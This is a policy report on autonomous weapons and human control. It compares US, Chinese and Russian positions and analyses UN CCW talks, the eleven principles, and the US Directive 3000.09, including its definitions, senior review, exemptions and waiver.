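# Military automation and human control: the positions of the United States, China and Russia

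## Who decides to fire, and what the main terms mean

The United States, China and Russia are all building weapons that do more of the fighting on their own. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, lists all three among the countries investing heavily in such weapons for use in the air, on land and at sea. All three governments also say that people will stay in control, and in 2019 they joined other states in affirming that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a Russian delegate said that human control helps to keep these weapons within the law and that each state should choose the form that control takes.

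A government that promises human control can choose what form that control takes. A soldier who watches a video feed and presses a button for each target controls an attack, and so, in a looser sense, does a commander who marks out a search area, launches a drone and turns to other work. The promise could refer to either, so understanding it requires knowing which part of an attack the person performs and what the government means by "select", "autonomous" and "control".

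### The steps of an attack

An attack with almost any guided weapon has six steps. A person or a machine has to find an object, identify it (as an enemy tank, say), select it from the objects around it, approve the attack, strike, and assess the damage.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons divide the sequence slightly differently. A draft resolution from PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, quotes the Red Cross's definition, which counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection, with attack as the other critical function. Sari's (2026) paper on target selection compares the American definition with one from the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body that discusses these weapons. The American definition describes a weapon that can "select and engage" targets, where "engage" means attack, and the chair's adds "identify".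 None of these definitions includes a step for approval, because they describe weapons that can go from selecting a target to attacking it without approval.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target and explodes. Suppose an army sends one to hunt tanks along a road behind enemy lines, and its software has a setting for each degree of human involvement.

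| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Munition | Munition | Munition |
| Identify | Munition suggests, operator checks the video | Munition, while the operator watches | Munition |
| Select | Operator | Munition | Munition |
| Approve | Operator, for this target | Nobody, though the operator can veto | Nobody after launch |
| Strike | Munition, on the operator's order | Munition, unless the operator stops it | Munition |
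| Assess | Operator | Operator | People, later, if they can see the site |

With a person in the loop, the munition attacks only if the operator approves. If the operator is unsure, or jamming cuts the radio link, it keeps circling. With a person on the loop, the munition attacks unless the operator vetoes it. How effective the veto is depends on how much time, information and attention the operator has. Someone watching one munition, with half a minute to look at the target, can catch a mistake, but someone supervising thirty probably can't. If the link fails, the operator can no longer veto the attack and is therefore out of the loop, unless the munition's makers programmed it to break off.

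Even when people are out of the loop, they choose the stretch of road to search, the kind of target and how long the search may last. But they make all these choices before launch, when nobody has yet seen the vehicles the weapon may attack.

According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair said on 4 September 2026 that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test, the munition is autonomous even when its operator approves every target, provided it can attack without that approval. US policy is similar. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs the Pentagon's own weapons, counts weapons with a person on the loop as autonomous, as well as those with a person out of it. It also requires a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes to go through the approval process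 for autonomous ones.

The word "select" also needs defining. An operator can specify one tank, a column of twelve, or "any tank in this valley". The GGE's chair drew the line between the last two. If the people planning the attack have themselves determined a particular formation, they have made the selection. If they name only a class of object and the weapon works out which objects belong to it, the weapon selects. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes an older US Army design in which an ATACMS missile would carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles that people had chosen. Each submunition would then search for a vehicle and attack it. A person can therefore be said to have selected the target even if nobody looked at the individual tank that the weapon hit.

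### Automatic weapons, autonomous weapons and software that advises

Hardly anyone calls a landmine autonomous, because it responds to one trigger, a person's step, in one way. An autonomous weapon has to interpret what its sensors detect in surroundings its designers could not specify in advance. PACE's draft resolution makes the same distinction by excluding automatic systems, and it also excludes remote-controlled systems in which a human keeps control throughout.

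Mines are easy to classify, but air defences are much harder. Many navies use the Phalanx, a gun that protects ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. The US Navy says it performs its own search, detection and evaluation. The dissertation chapter *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It acknowledges that such weapons have arguably been in service for decades, depending on how one reads the technical specifications. Governments can benefit from this ambiguity. A government can set a high threshold for autonomy and say it owns no autonomous weapons, or set a low one and say that such weapons are old, familiar and mostly defensive.

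Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve but fire nothing themselves, fall outside the category of autonomous weapons. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, distinguishes tools that help an operator identify targets from weapons that attack without further approval, and the Pentagon's directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Yet such software can find and identify the targets for a whole campaign and do most of the selecting. A person formally stays in the loop, but how much thought goes into each approval depends on how many targets arrive in an hour and whether the person can check them against anything except the software's own output.

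People tend to trust what a machine tells them, which is called automation bias. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems, the term used at the UN), called for states to reduce this bias as far as possible. But the draft covered only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets on their own. It did not cover software that only advises, where the same bias can do just as much damage.

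### Three standards of human involvement

"Human in the loop" describes a procedure in which no attack goes ahead without a person's approval. It is the easiest of the standards to check, but it does not measure how carefully the person decides, since an operator who approves every suggestion after two seconds satisfies it.

The American standard requires engineers to design weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. The Pentagon does not fix a level or require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise that judgment before launch by deciding that this weapon suits this stretch of road. All three settings of the munition could meet this standard.

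Many states and campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand and be able to direct each use of force. Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon without having meaningful control over it. The statement also welcomes draft measures to give operators understandable interfaces and train them in what a system can and cannot do. A hurried operator in the loop might not have meaningful human control. A munition with a person on the loop, used over a small patch of empty sea, could qualify, depending on how strictly one reads "direct".

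Even people sympathetic to meaningful control disagree about how uniform it should be. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) doubt that a single protocol would work for every weapon, from one that attacks targets of opportunity among civilians to one that shoots down incoming rockets. Milder control may be enough for some defensive systems. They also object to a Dutch approach, which they read as leaving a weapon unrestrained once launched, and they find that most troubling where civilians are present. Their objections seem right, but if the standard varies with the situation, somebody has to decide what each situation requires, and in practice that will be the army using the weapon.

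The GGE's compromise phrase for a time was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Rolling text spelled out some of what this would involve:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- some way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself

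Applied to the munition over the road, these would leave the out-of-the-loop setting available, inside a box that people had drawn.

Delegates disputed individual words in this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, urged the GGE to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". By the end of the September session, delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". Türkiye told the meeting that these words should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

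### What the law of war requires

All these phrases draw on international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Three of its duties are relevant to autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the strike if the facts change.

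Each duty applies at a different stage of the munition's flight. Distinction applies at the identify step, where software has a fair chance of recognizing a tank but a poor one of telling a fighter from a farmer carrying a rifle. Proportionality applies at approval, when somebody has to weigh the military value of destroying a tank against the likely harm to civilians, such as those on a bus that has just pulled up beside it. When the human is out of the loop, the commander must make that judgment before launch and hope that it still holds when the munition dives. The duty to call off an attack becomes hard to perform once nobody can reach the weapon, but it doesn't pass to the machine. The GGE's draft stated that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

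On this basis, Human Rights Watch (2019) argued that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to comply at all, since they lack the human judgment needed to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in changing situations. By contrast, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how armies may use such weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The United States went further in a November 2026 working paper that Edwards quotes, arguing that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risks to civilians.

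The strength of the Human Rights Watch argument depends on the mission. It is very strong for a weapon that roams a city for hours, because no commander could foresee who will be standing next to the target, but weak for one that searches a few square kilometres of open desert for ten minutes, because the commander can do the weighing in advance. Governments mostly accept that the law applies, but they differ on whether it is enough. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia say it is, while the Red Cross says it does not sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomous weapons.

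### The UN talks and the eleven principles

States argue about these questions mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has 128 states parties, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as incendiary ones. Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took them over in 2017. The GGE discusses the issues and makes recommendations to the parties, which make decisions at their annual meetings or at a review conference every few years. The work is slow, with thirty days of formal GGE meetings between 2024 and 2026.

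Both bodies work by consensus, so one determined objector can stop a text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the GGE's last week of work, includes an example. Some delegations refused a paragraph containing "shall", which sounded to them like treaty language. The chair thought that "should" might weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph. Agreed CCW texts are therefore a better guide to the minimum that the United States, China and Russia all accept than to what any of them wants. In November 2026 the parties settled for further talks aimed at new rules within two years, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported.

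The best-known of the agreed texts is a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019 and which the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) reproduces. China, Russia and the United States all took part in that meeting. Several of the principles deal with legal reviews, protection against hacking, and keeping the weapons away from terrorists. One warns policymakers against describing the technology as if it were human. Three concern the role of people:

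- Principle (b): humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This applies across a weapon's whole life cycle.
- Principle (c): the interaction between human and machine should ensure that use of the weapon complies with the law. It may take various forms and come at various stages of the life cycle.
- Principle (d): states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.

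Principle (c) was the only addition in 2019; the others, as the British campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out, dated from the year before. It is also the most permissive of the three. If interaction can come at any stage, it can come during design or planning, and nothing in the list requires a state to have a person approve a target or watch the strike. Likewise, a commander can hold responsibility under principle (b) while having no way to reach the weapon. An army could send the munition over the road with its human out of the loop and still comply with all eleven principles, so long as a commander answered for the launch and the attack stayed within the law.

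## The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2023

The United States had written rules on autonomous weapons seven years before the CCW parties endorsed those principles. On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive is an internal order that binds the Pentagon's civilian staff and armed forces, but not the CIA or the police, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without the consent of Congress.

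The directive came out two days after Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as a rejection of that call, with a presumption that the United States would develop and use such weapons under guidelines. Gubrud was right about the presumption, but two days was too short a time to write the directive in response to the report, and a Pentagon working group had drafted it. The US Department of Defense described the directive's purpose more narrowly, as assigning responsibilities and reducing the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", roughly attacks on people or things that nobody meant to target.

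The Pentagon has to revise, extend or cancel its directives every ten years. It renewed this one in 2017 without changing the substance, and on 25 January 2023 Kathleen Hicks, by then Deputy Secretary, signed a new version. Besides the ten-year rule, officials cited new technology, a reorganized department and a changed security environment. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, gives misunderstanding of the policy as another reason in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He recalls that campaigners imagined a secret stock of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned autonomous weapons altogether.

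An unnamed official quoted by Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". That fairly describes the structure, which kept the central requirement, the core definitions, the two-stage review and the waiver. But some of the smaller edits changed which weapons need approval, adding some and exempting others.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

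The directive's central sentence requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. The 2023 version changed only one verb in it, from "shall" to "will", which a Pentagon official attributed to the house style guide. Scharre (2023), who led the 2012 drafting, points out in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, that American diplomats had built their position at the UN around the phrase on human judgment, so any change to it would have been very significant.

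The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. Horowitz told reporters so on the day of its release, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. It also does not require a human in the loop. That phrase appears in neither version, and Horowitz says the drafters left it out on purpose.

Senior officers have often misunderstood this policy. Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS paper, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, gives two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize each engagement. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, thought that it required a person in the decision cycle for any lethal attack on a human being. Both were wrong, and Pelini's mistake was odd because the directive expressly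 exempts many such defences from senior review.

The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop persisted after the 2023 update. In June 2026, after President Trump had ordered another update, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz traces such statements to a confusion between two levels of command. Someone always authorizes the use of force in an operation, but whether a person approves the particular target is a separate question. If "in the loop" means only that someone authorized the use of force, it also applies to an ordinary artillery shell, so it can't show whether a weapon is autonomous.

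The US government's fullest explanation of "appropriate" is in a paper of August 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The paper calls the word "a flexible term" and rejects any "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgment. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also from the Congressional Research Service, explains that a person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

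Horowitz's first example is the Phalanx gun, which an operator normally controls directly but can switch to an automatic mode when more missiles are coming than a person can track. The commander exercises judgment in authorizing the gun's use, and the operator does so again in switching modes. The second example is a hypothetical missile that a crew fires at enemy aircraft where radio links don't work. It looks for a target with image-recognition software, and nobody can call it back. In Horowitz's view, the commander still exercises judgment by authorizing the missile's use and the crew by launching it, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. Horowitz finds it harder to judge the case of an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends out to shoot down any enemy bombers it identifies. An autonomous tank, Horowitz writes, would be among the hardest weapons to build and test, because a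 ground battlefield contains so many different things.

The comparison with today's missiles works well for a short flight towards aircraft that the crew has good reason to think are hostile. It gets weaker as the search gets longer, and the directive doesn't specify when a judgment made before launch stops being enough.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The directive partly answers the second objection by requiring senior officials to check some weapons against this standard before anyone can develop or field them, but it does not answer the first. A flexible standard suits a department that buys everything from ship defences to drones, but it leaves outsiders with no way to show that a weapon fails to meet it. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves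 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the standard still lacked a clear definition and reported that a Senate committee wanted to define it by law.

The 2023 revision also removed several references to "control". For example, the 2012 text referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the new one refers to such parties interfering with the system. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that keeping only "judgment" was cleaner. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the physical act of stopping a weapon and the mental act of deciding to. Horowitz argues that the broader demand for "meaningful human control" implies a degree of supervision that many existing precision weapons, let alone unguided ones, don't meet.

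### Which weapons count as autonomous

Everything in the review process depends on how officials classify a weapon. The US Department of Defense defines the main terms as follows:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once somebody has activated it, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
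- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.
- A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify.

The Congressional Research Service describes semi-autonomous weapons as systems with the human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons as systems with the human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons as systems with the human out of the loop.

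These definitions depend on whether the weapon itself can select and engage targets, as CSIS explains, not on whether it uses artificial intelligence. Israel's decades-old Harpy drone qualifies as autonomous without machine learning. It can circle for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches a stored list of enemy radars, then dive on the source. A hypersonic missile that used AI only to adjust its flight path would not qualify.

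The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, but crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

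The directive leaves a gap because it defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do. A missile that locks on after launch can hit a ship that nobody chose, if that ship sails into the seeker's view. It still counts as semi-autonomous because its users intend it to hit only the ship they selected. The same missile might well count as autonomous under the GGE chair's test, which is based on capability alone.

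The 2012 text used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, which caused considerable confusion. Scharre considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text, because it settles how much a weapon can do before it stops being semi-autonomous. A munition that hunts tanks along a road is semi-autonomous if it attacks a particular column and autonomous if it searches for any tank of a certain model, which is the same distinction the GGE's chair drew. The definition doesn't settle how long a group stays the same group, though. By the time the munition arrives, half the column may have driven off and other vehicles may have joined the rest.

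The 2023 revision also changed the definition of target selection, from the "determination" that a weapon should attack a target to the "identification" of a target for engagement. This makes the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons slightly less clear, because semi-autonomous software is allowed to identify potential targets.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has a critical gap because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and calls for an update. Scharre and Horowitz, who worked on the two texts, had already given their views. Scharre thought that the 2023 glossary addressed the core of the problem. Horowitz blamed the "loop" terminology, which suggests that someone constantly watches each weapon, and proposed dropping it. Pelini, Murray and the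 official who spoke in June 2026 all described the policy as keeping a human in the loop, which supports Horowitz's view. But better communication would not close the gap between what a weapon can do and what its users intend. The glossary also doesn't define "AI-enabled", although CSIS had asked for a definition. Adding a few sentences to the glossary could fix both problems.

### The senior review

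All American weapons go through testing and legal review. Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons outside the exempt classes, once before formal development and again before fielding. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at a budget and design checkpoint called Milestone B. The table lists what the officials must verify under the 2023 text.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
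|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned uses | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
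| Time and place | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is a system for spotting changes that could cause failures |
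| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have covered realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training, and controls that are easy to understand and can turn functions on and off |
| AI, if the weapon has any | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Its use follows those principles |
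| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

In 2012 the same three officials handled both stages, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's highest-ranking officer. The items on AI and on the risk to non-targets are new. Scharre thinks the item on non-targets is important, since much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong target.

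Former insiders differ on how demanding this process is. Allen calls it "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz calls it a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should be able to meet. Their accounts are more compatible than they seem, because most items on the list repeat ordinary requirements, but it is hard to get three very senior people to approve a weapon.

The 2023 text also requires a new review for a weapon modified after approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. CSIS had worried that every retraining of a machine-learning model might trigger a new review. Under this wording routine retraining should not, but the directive gives no measure for deciding when a difference is substantial.

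Much of the rewriting aimed to make the review process usable. According to Scharre, the old text didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask. Under the new one, requests go to the Under Secretary for Policy, and a new working group advises whether a weapon needs review and helps prepare the case, but doesn't make the decision. The directive also requires the Pentagon's buying office to have programmes document any claim that a weapon is exempt. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the longer text might look daunting, but he saw it as a green light for project managers, who now knew which requirements they had to meet.

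Research, prototypes and experiments need no senior approval, and Horowitz lists the belief that they do among the myths that hold back development. However, the 2023 glossary counts making a weapon available for operational use as fielding, even if the weapon is still officially a prototype. A team may therefore build and test an experimental autonomous drone without the three officials' approval, but it needs their approval before sending the drone to war, unless the drone is exempt or has a waiver.

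### Exemptions, exclusions and the waiver

Four classes of weapon don't need senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode intended for autonomous use.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that again target only equipment.
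4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some kinds of jamming do.

Weapons exempt from the review must still meet the standard of human judgment and pass the tests. The third exempt class is new, and the second is wider than before. In 2012 the second class covered human-supervised weapons used for local defense of a crewed base or platform, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The new text uses "materiel targets" instead, which Scharre considers a shorter way of saying the same thing. An autonomous weapon that targets people is therefore never exempt under this class, but it isn't banned and can go through the review.

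The larger change is that the weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the people it defends. Under the old rule, someone nearby could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now it can be elsewhere on a network. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could still fire if the network failed with nobody on site, which could save lives during a missile attack or kill people if the weapon had a fault. It noted that Patriot launchers had fired in error in 2003. The directive does not say so explicitly, but a weapon that kept firing after losing its link would arguably not be exempt. To qualify as operator-supervised, a weapon must let operators end an attack even when something has failed, and the glossary lists degraded communications among the causes of failure.

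The 2012 text was more explicit about lost links, though only for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications failed, these weapons were not to start choosing their own targets. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but its new condition on the first class largely replaces it. A drone designed to choose targets whenever jamming cut it off would have an autonomous mode, and would need review. The officials could then approve it, however, whereas the 2012 text barred designers of semi-autonomous drones from building in that behaviour.

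The third class has drawn the sharpest criticism. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without anybody senior having approved the cannon, as long as it didn't target humans, even though tanks usually have people inside. Scharre noticed that this class lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks that limits the second. Together these points make a serious loophole. An operator must still supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, but the text doesn't limit how far from the vehicle, or how early, it may "defend".

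The US Department of Defense excludes from the directive cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (by laser or wire, for example), mines, unexploded ordnance and systems that are not weapons. Cyber capabilities are a large omission, since they can work at high speed with nobody watching. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons leaves out software that only recommends targets. Sales abroad follow the ordinary export rules. Human Rights Watch complains that the United States loses exclusive control of the weapons it sells.

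The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. Scharre calls the provision an "escape clause" and points to a small change in the list of officials who can request a waiver. The 2012 text joined them with "and", while the 2023 text uses "or", so in theory one of them can now ask alone.

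Under the 2012 text, the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. A second edit drops this restriction. A separate paragraph limits the effect of this change, because it still requires the armed services to have lawyers review every such weapon they mean to acquire. The waiver also leaves in place the testing rules and the sentence on human judgment, but it can remove the duty of three senior officials to verify that these requirements have been met. A defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

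### Testing and acceptable failure

The testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must try hardware and software under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and attack the system's computers as a hacker would. For weapons with AI, they must check that the AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it rapidly on new data. After the first operational tests, any change to the weapon needs enough testing to show that it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature.

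The 2023 text added a geographic limit. A weapon must complete its attacks within an area, as well as a time, consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons with no bounds in time or geography. This requirement is the closest the directive comes to a prohibition, but it sets no maximum area or time, so a commander could in principle intend a very large area and a very long search.

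The 2023 directive uses softer wording in other places. The 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new one requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. Human Rights Watch counted six uses of "sufficient confidence" in the new text and none in the old. The phrase describes more accurately what testing can achieve, since no set of trials can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy. But it is a weaker requirement, because somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

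The directive defines a failure as any loss of intended function or inability to perform as designed, and lists causes ranging from human error and coding mistakes to jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The 2023 text adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than aiming for "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". All armies accept some risk of error with every weapon, so this is not peculiar to autonomy. The Pentagon published no figure for an acceptable level, but it told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

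Human Rights Watch also objected to a change in the definition of "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators didn't intend to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. The group feared that the Pentagon would no longer try to prevent harm to civilians when an attack damages things around its target. A Pentagon official replied that the aim had been to broaden the term. The objection seems overstated, because both definitions also include collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

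### Which weapons have gone through review

Very little is public about how the senior review has been used. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo it. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to put a weapon through the review, and took this as proof of how demanding the process was. The process could also have gone unused, however easy or hard it was, if many insiders thought that autonomous weapons were forbidden and the rest didn't know where to send a request. Breaking Defense also raised the possibility that some programmes had obtained waivers.

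After the 2023 rewrite of the directive, the Pentagon stopped saying whether any weapon had been through the review process. Campaigners asked at a briefing that January but were told only that the official could not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) records months of similar replies, with no reason given. The one exception came in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the outlet that the department had "started that process", but could not say much more because the details were "not unclassified". The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then, though it could also refer to preparations.

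The Pentagon could say in 2019 that the number of reviews was zero, but four years later it could not give a number. That is harder to justify than secrecy about a particular weapon's abilities. Congress has since required a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which lets its defence committees check whether the process works. The public has no such means, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them.

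## First plans for robotic forces and first promises of human control, 2013 to 2018

By early 2019 no American weapon had gone through the directive's senior review, but the Pentagon's leaders had said for years that machines would take over more of the fighting. Russian and Chinese officers made similar forecasts. When any of them promised human control, they mostly did so in speeches and interviews, which were not binding.

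### The American "third offset"

Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, promoted the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy. An offset counters an enemy's strengths with better technology and new ways of using it, instead of matching the enemy's forces tank for tank. The United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter the larger Soviet armies in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. By 2015 Work believed that Russia and China were close to matching the United States in guided weapons, and he wanted the next advantage to come from artificial intelligence and autonomy.

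Work presented an early version of the idea publicly at the Army War College on 8 April 2015, The Washington Times (2015) reported. On 10 September he told the Royal United Services Institute in London that the strategy would rest on "human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming", according to Defense News (2015). He gave a much fuller account at CNAS on 14 December, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Collaboration meant machines that help people decide, such as the F-35 pilot's helmet, which merges data from all around the aircraft into one display. Combat teaming meant people fighting alongside uncrewed systems, as Apache helicopter crews already did with Gray Eagle drones. Work also wanted a single mission commander to direct a whole swarm.

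In one of his examples, a ship fires seven missiles at a group of enemy vessels, and one missile flies high to watch how the vessels defend themselves. It reports anything new to a learning machine, which suggests a response. The mission commander then adjusts the software of the next seven missiles. The example shows that he expected a person to make decisions between salvos, while the missiles would respond on their own to whatever they met in flight.

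The last of Work's five components was weapons that could keep operating under jamming and cyberattack. He first called them "semi-autonomous weapons" and, a few minutes later, "autonomous weapons". Under the directive, which Work's office issues, the distinction can determine whether a weapon needs senior review.

Work said that the decision to use lethal force should belong to people alone, but he made exceptions for defence against attacks that arrive too fast for people to respond. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, already works out which rockets will land on empty ground and does not fire at them. He argued that a human operator cannot keep up with a determined cyber attacker. He also described research programmes that would let an aircraft work out how to counter an unfamiliar enemy signal during the mission. Previously, the pilot had to bring the data home for analysis.

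These exceptions fit the directive, which makes similar allowances for air defence, jamming and cyber capabilities. But Work justified his exceptions by the need for speed, which applies to much more than air defence. In the same speech he described a "new speed of war" in eastern Ukraine, where commanders told the Americans that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their using a radio. If a machine may decide whenever the enemy is faster than a person, the list of exceptions will grow as enemies get faster. Work was still offering reassurance in 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he told the Air Force Association's conference that the aim was to enhance and accelerate human control, and that nobody was building "Skynet", the machine intelligence that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

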